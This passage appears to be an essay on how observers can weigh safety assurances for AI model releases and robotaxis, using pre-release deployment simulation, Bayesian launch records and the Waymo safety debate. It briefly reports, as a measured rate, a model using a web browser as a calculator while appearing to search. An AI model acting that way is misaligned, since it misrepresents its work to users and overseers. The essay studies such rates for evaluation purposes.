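An observer should first restate the assurance as a claim that could be proved false. "Our safest model yet" might become "in its first three months, the new model will give harmful medical advice in fewer conversations per 100,000 than the old one did, as judged by doctors the company didn't choose". The company may not accept this version, but if nobody can write a testable version that it would accept, the original deserves almost no weight. The observer should also specify how much use the claim covers because, as Jones and colleagues warn, a model can pass a small test and still fail at scale.

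The next step is to find a comparable past launch, usually that of the developer's previous model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by researchers at OpenAI, gives some evidence of how well such a launch predicts the next one. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and compared the forecasts with the rates in actual use.

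Across three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. A much cruder forecast assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation came closer than this for 11 of the 20 behaviours but did no better overall. It was more useful when a rate changed by at least half, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases.

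An outsider who knows the old model's rate therefore has a reasonable forecast of the new model's rate, though with a wide margin of error. Outsiders can also run a rougher simulation themselves. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Neither version would reliably detect a disaster too rare to appear in the sample.

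If nobody has published the old model's rate, the observer can count launches instead. Suppose a developer had to withdraw or restrict two of its last five models within three months of launch, and the observer, before seeing this record, expected that to happen in one launch out of five. If that expectation deserves as much weight as five launches, it counts as one problem in five launches. Adding the developer's record gives three problems in ten launches, so the chance of trouble with the next model is 30%.

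Before the launch, the observer should also write down what would change that figure and by how much. If only 30% of serious problems become public within three months, three months without a reported problem would lower the chance of a problem only from 30% to 23%. A clean report from an independent evaluator might be stronger evidence. If 80% of sound models and 40% of flawed ones would get such a report, it would lower the chance from 30% to 18%.

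Writing down the test in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. OpenAI's researchers registered three hypotheses. One was that their simulation would forecast better than the previous model's rates did, and they had to report that the data did not support it. Their procedure was imperfect because they updated the forecasting method after GPT-5.4 came out, but they fixed the forecasts before looking at the results.

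### The cost of too much doubt

A regulator who discounts a true assurance too heavily may keep a safer system off the road, leading to deaths and injuries it would have prevented. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that estimates how many lives such a delay could lose. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers, improve to 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect, and they save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

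The early cars do better in the model because they start replacing human drivers 20 years sooner and because the model assumes that driving more miles makes them improve faster. It also assumes that the cars are 10% safer on the day they go on sale, which an observer of a launch doesn't know. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. RAND discloses that her husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and says this did not influence the research.

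Critics reply that a premature launch can also lead to deaths. Koopman (2023) listed "Future net risk improvement justifies taking chances" among the industry's overstated claims. Gustav Markkula, a transport researcher at the University of Leeds, told Professional Engineering that cars that crash in new ways could lose public acceptance even if they crash less often on average. Kalra similarly said that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry, and that the right time to launch was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

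The benefit also depends on what the robotaxis replace. Zipper argues that comfortable, private rides could increase total driving, so deaths might not fall even if each mile became safer. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* adds that the United States had fewer than 4,000 robotaxis and 285 million registered vehicles, so the present fleet can barely affect the 36,640 road deaths recorded in 2025. Waymo's cars drove roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, a distance over which human drivers would have had about one death. Taking the fleet off the road for those six months would have led to perhaps one more death and, by Waymo's estimate, about 310 more injury crashes. The greater harm would come later, if the pause slowed the fleet's growth.

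Observers can also discount an assurance too much because they rely on the wrong data. Zipper reported a researcher's calculation that Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, while American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death, which made Waymo look worse. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that this compares involvements in fatal crashes with deaths. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles, so the fair human figure is one involvement per 56 million miles, slightly worse than Waymo's. The writer, whose wife works at Google, argued that data on injuries and airbag deployments, which are far more common than deaths, show conclusively that Waymo has a better crash record than human drivers.

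Credibility weighting explains how both sides could feel sure. At a rate of one fatal crash involvement per 56 million miles, human drivers would have had 2.27 in 127 million miles, and Waymo had two. With the original prior, the estimated ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate is (4 + 2)/(4 + 2.27), a reduction of about 4%. The record of deaths alone therefore barely changes the observer's estimate, while the injury record supports a reduction of about 80%. Someone who demands proof about deaths will discount Waymo's safety almost completely for years, despite strong evidence about the crashes that most often lead to deaths.

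An average can still hide a serious problem. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a country where driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on marked crossings. Few people would accept that. An observer needs a separate estimate for each group or hazard that matters, and a company's record on one may deserve a much larger discount than its record on another.

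The two camps disagree less than they seem to about companies with safety records like Waymo's. Koopman, in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, accepts that it would be hard to justify holding back cars that were already 100 times safer than human drivers. He objects to launching cars that are only about as safe as human drivers, with wide uncertainty. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* calls for cities to welcome driverless cars quickly, but only from companies that have shown a record like Waymo's, and it says no other company has.

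For a company without such a record, expanding in stages limits both kinds of error. The robotaxi discussed earlier had two injury crashes in its first million miles. Its maker might want to replace 100 million miles of human driving a year, a distance over which human drivers would have 400 injury crashes. At an estimated 25% reduction, each year of delay would allow about 100 crashes that the cars would have prevented, but there is still a 19% chance that the cars are worse than human drivers. Driving nine million more miles first would settle most of that doubt. Even if the cars turned out to be twice as dangerous as human drivers, the trial would cause about 36 extra injury crashes, compared with 400 in a single year at full scale.
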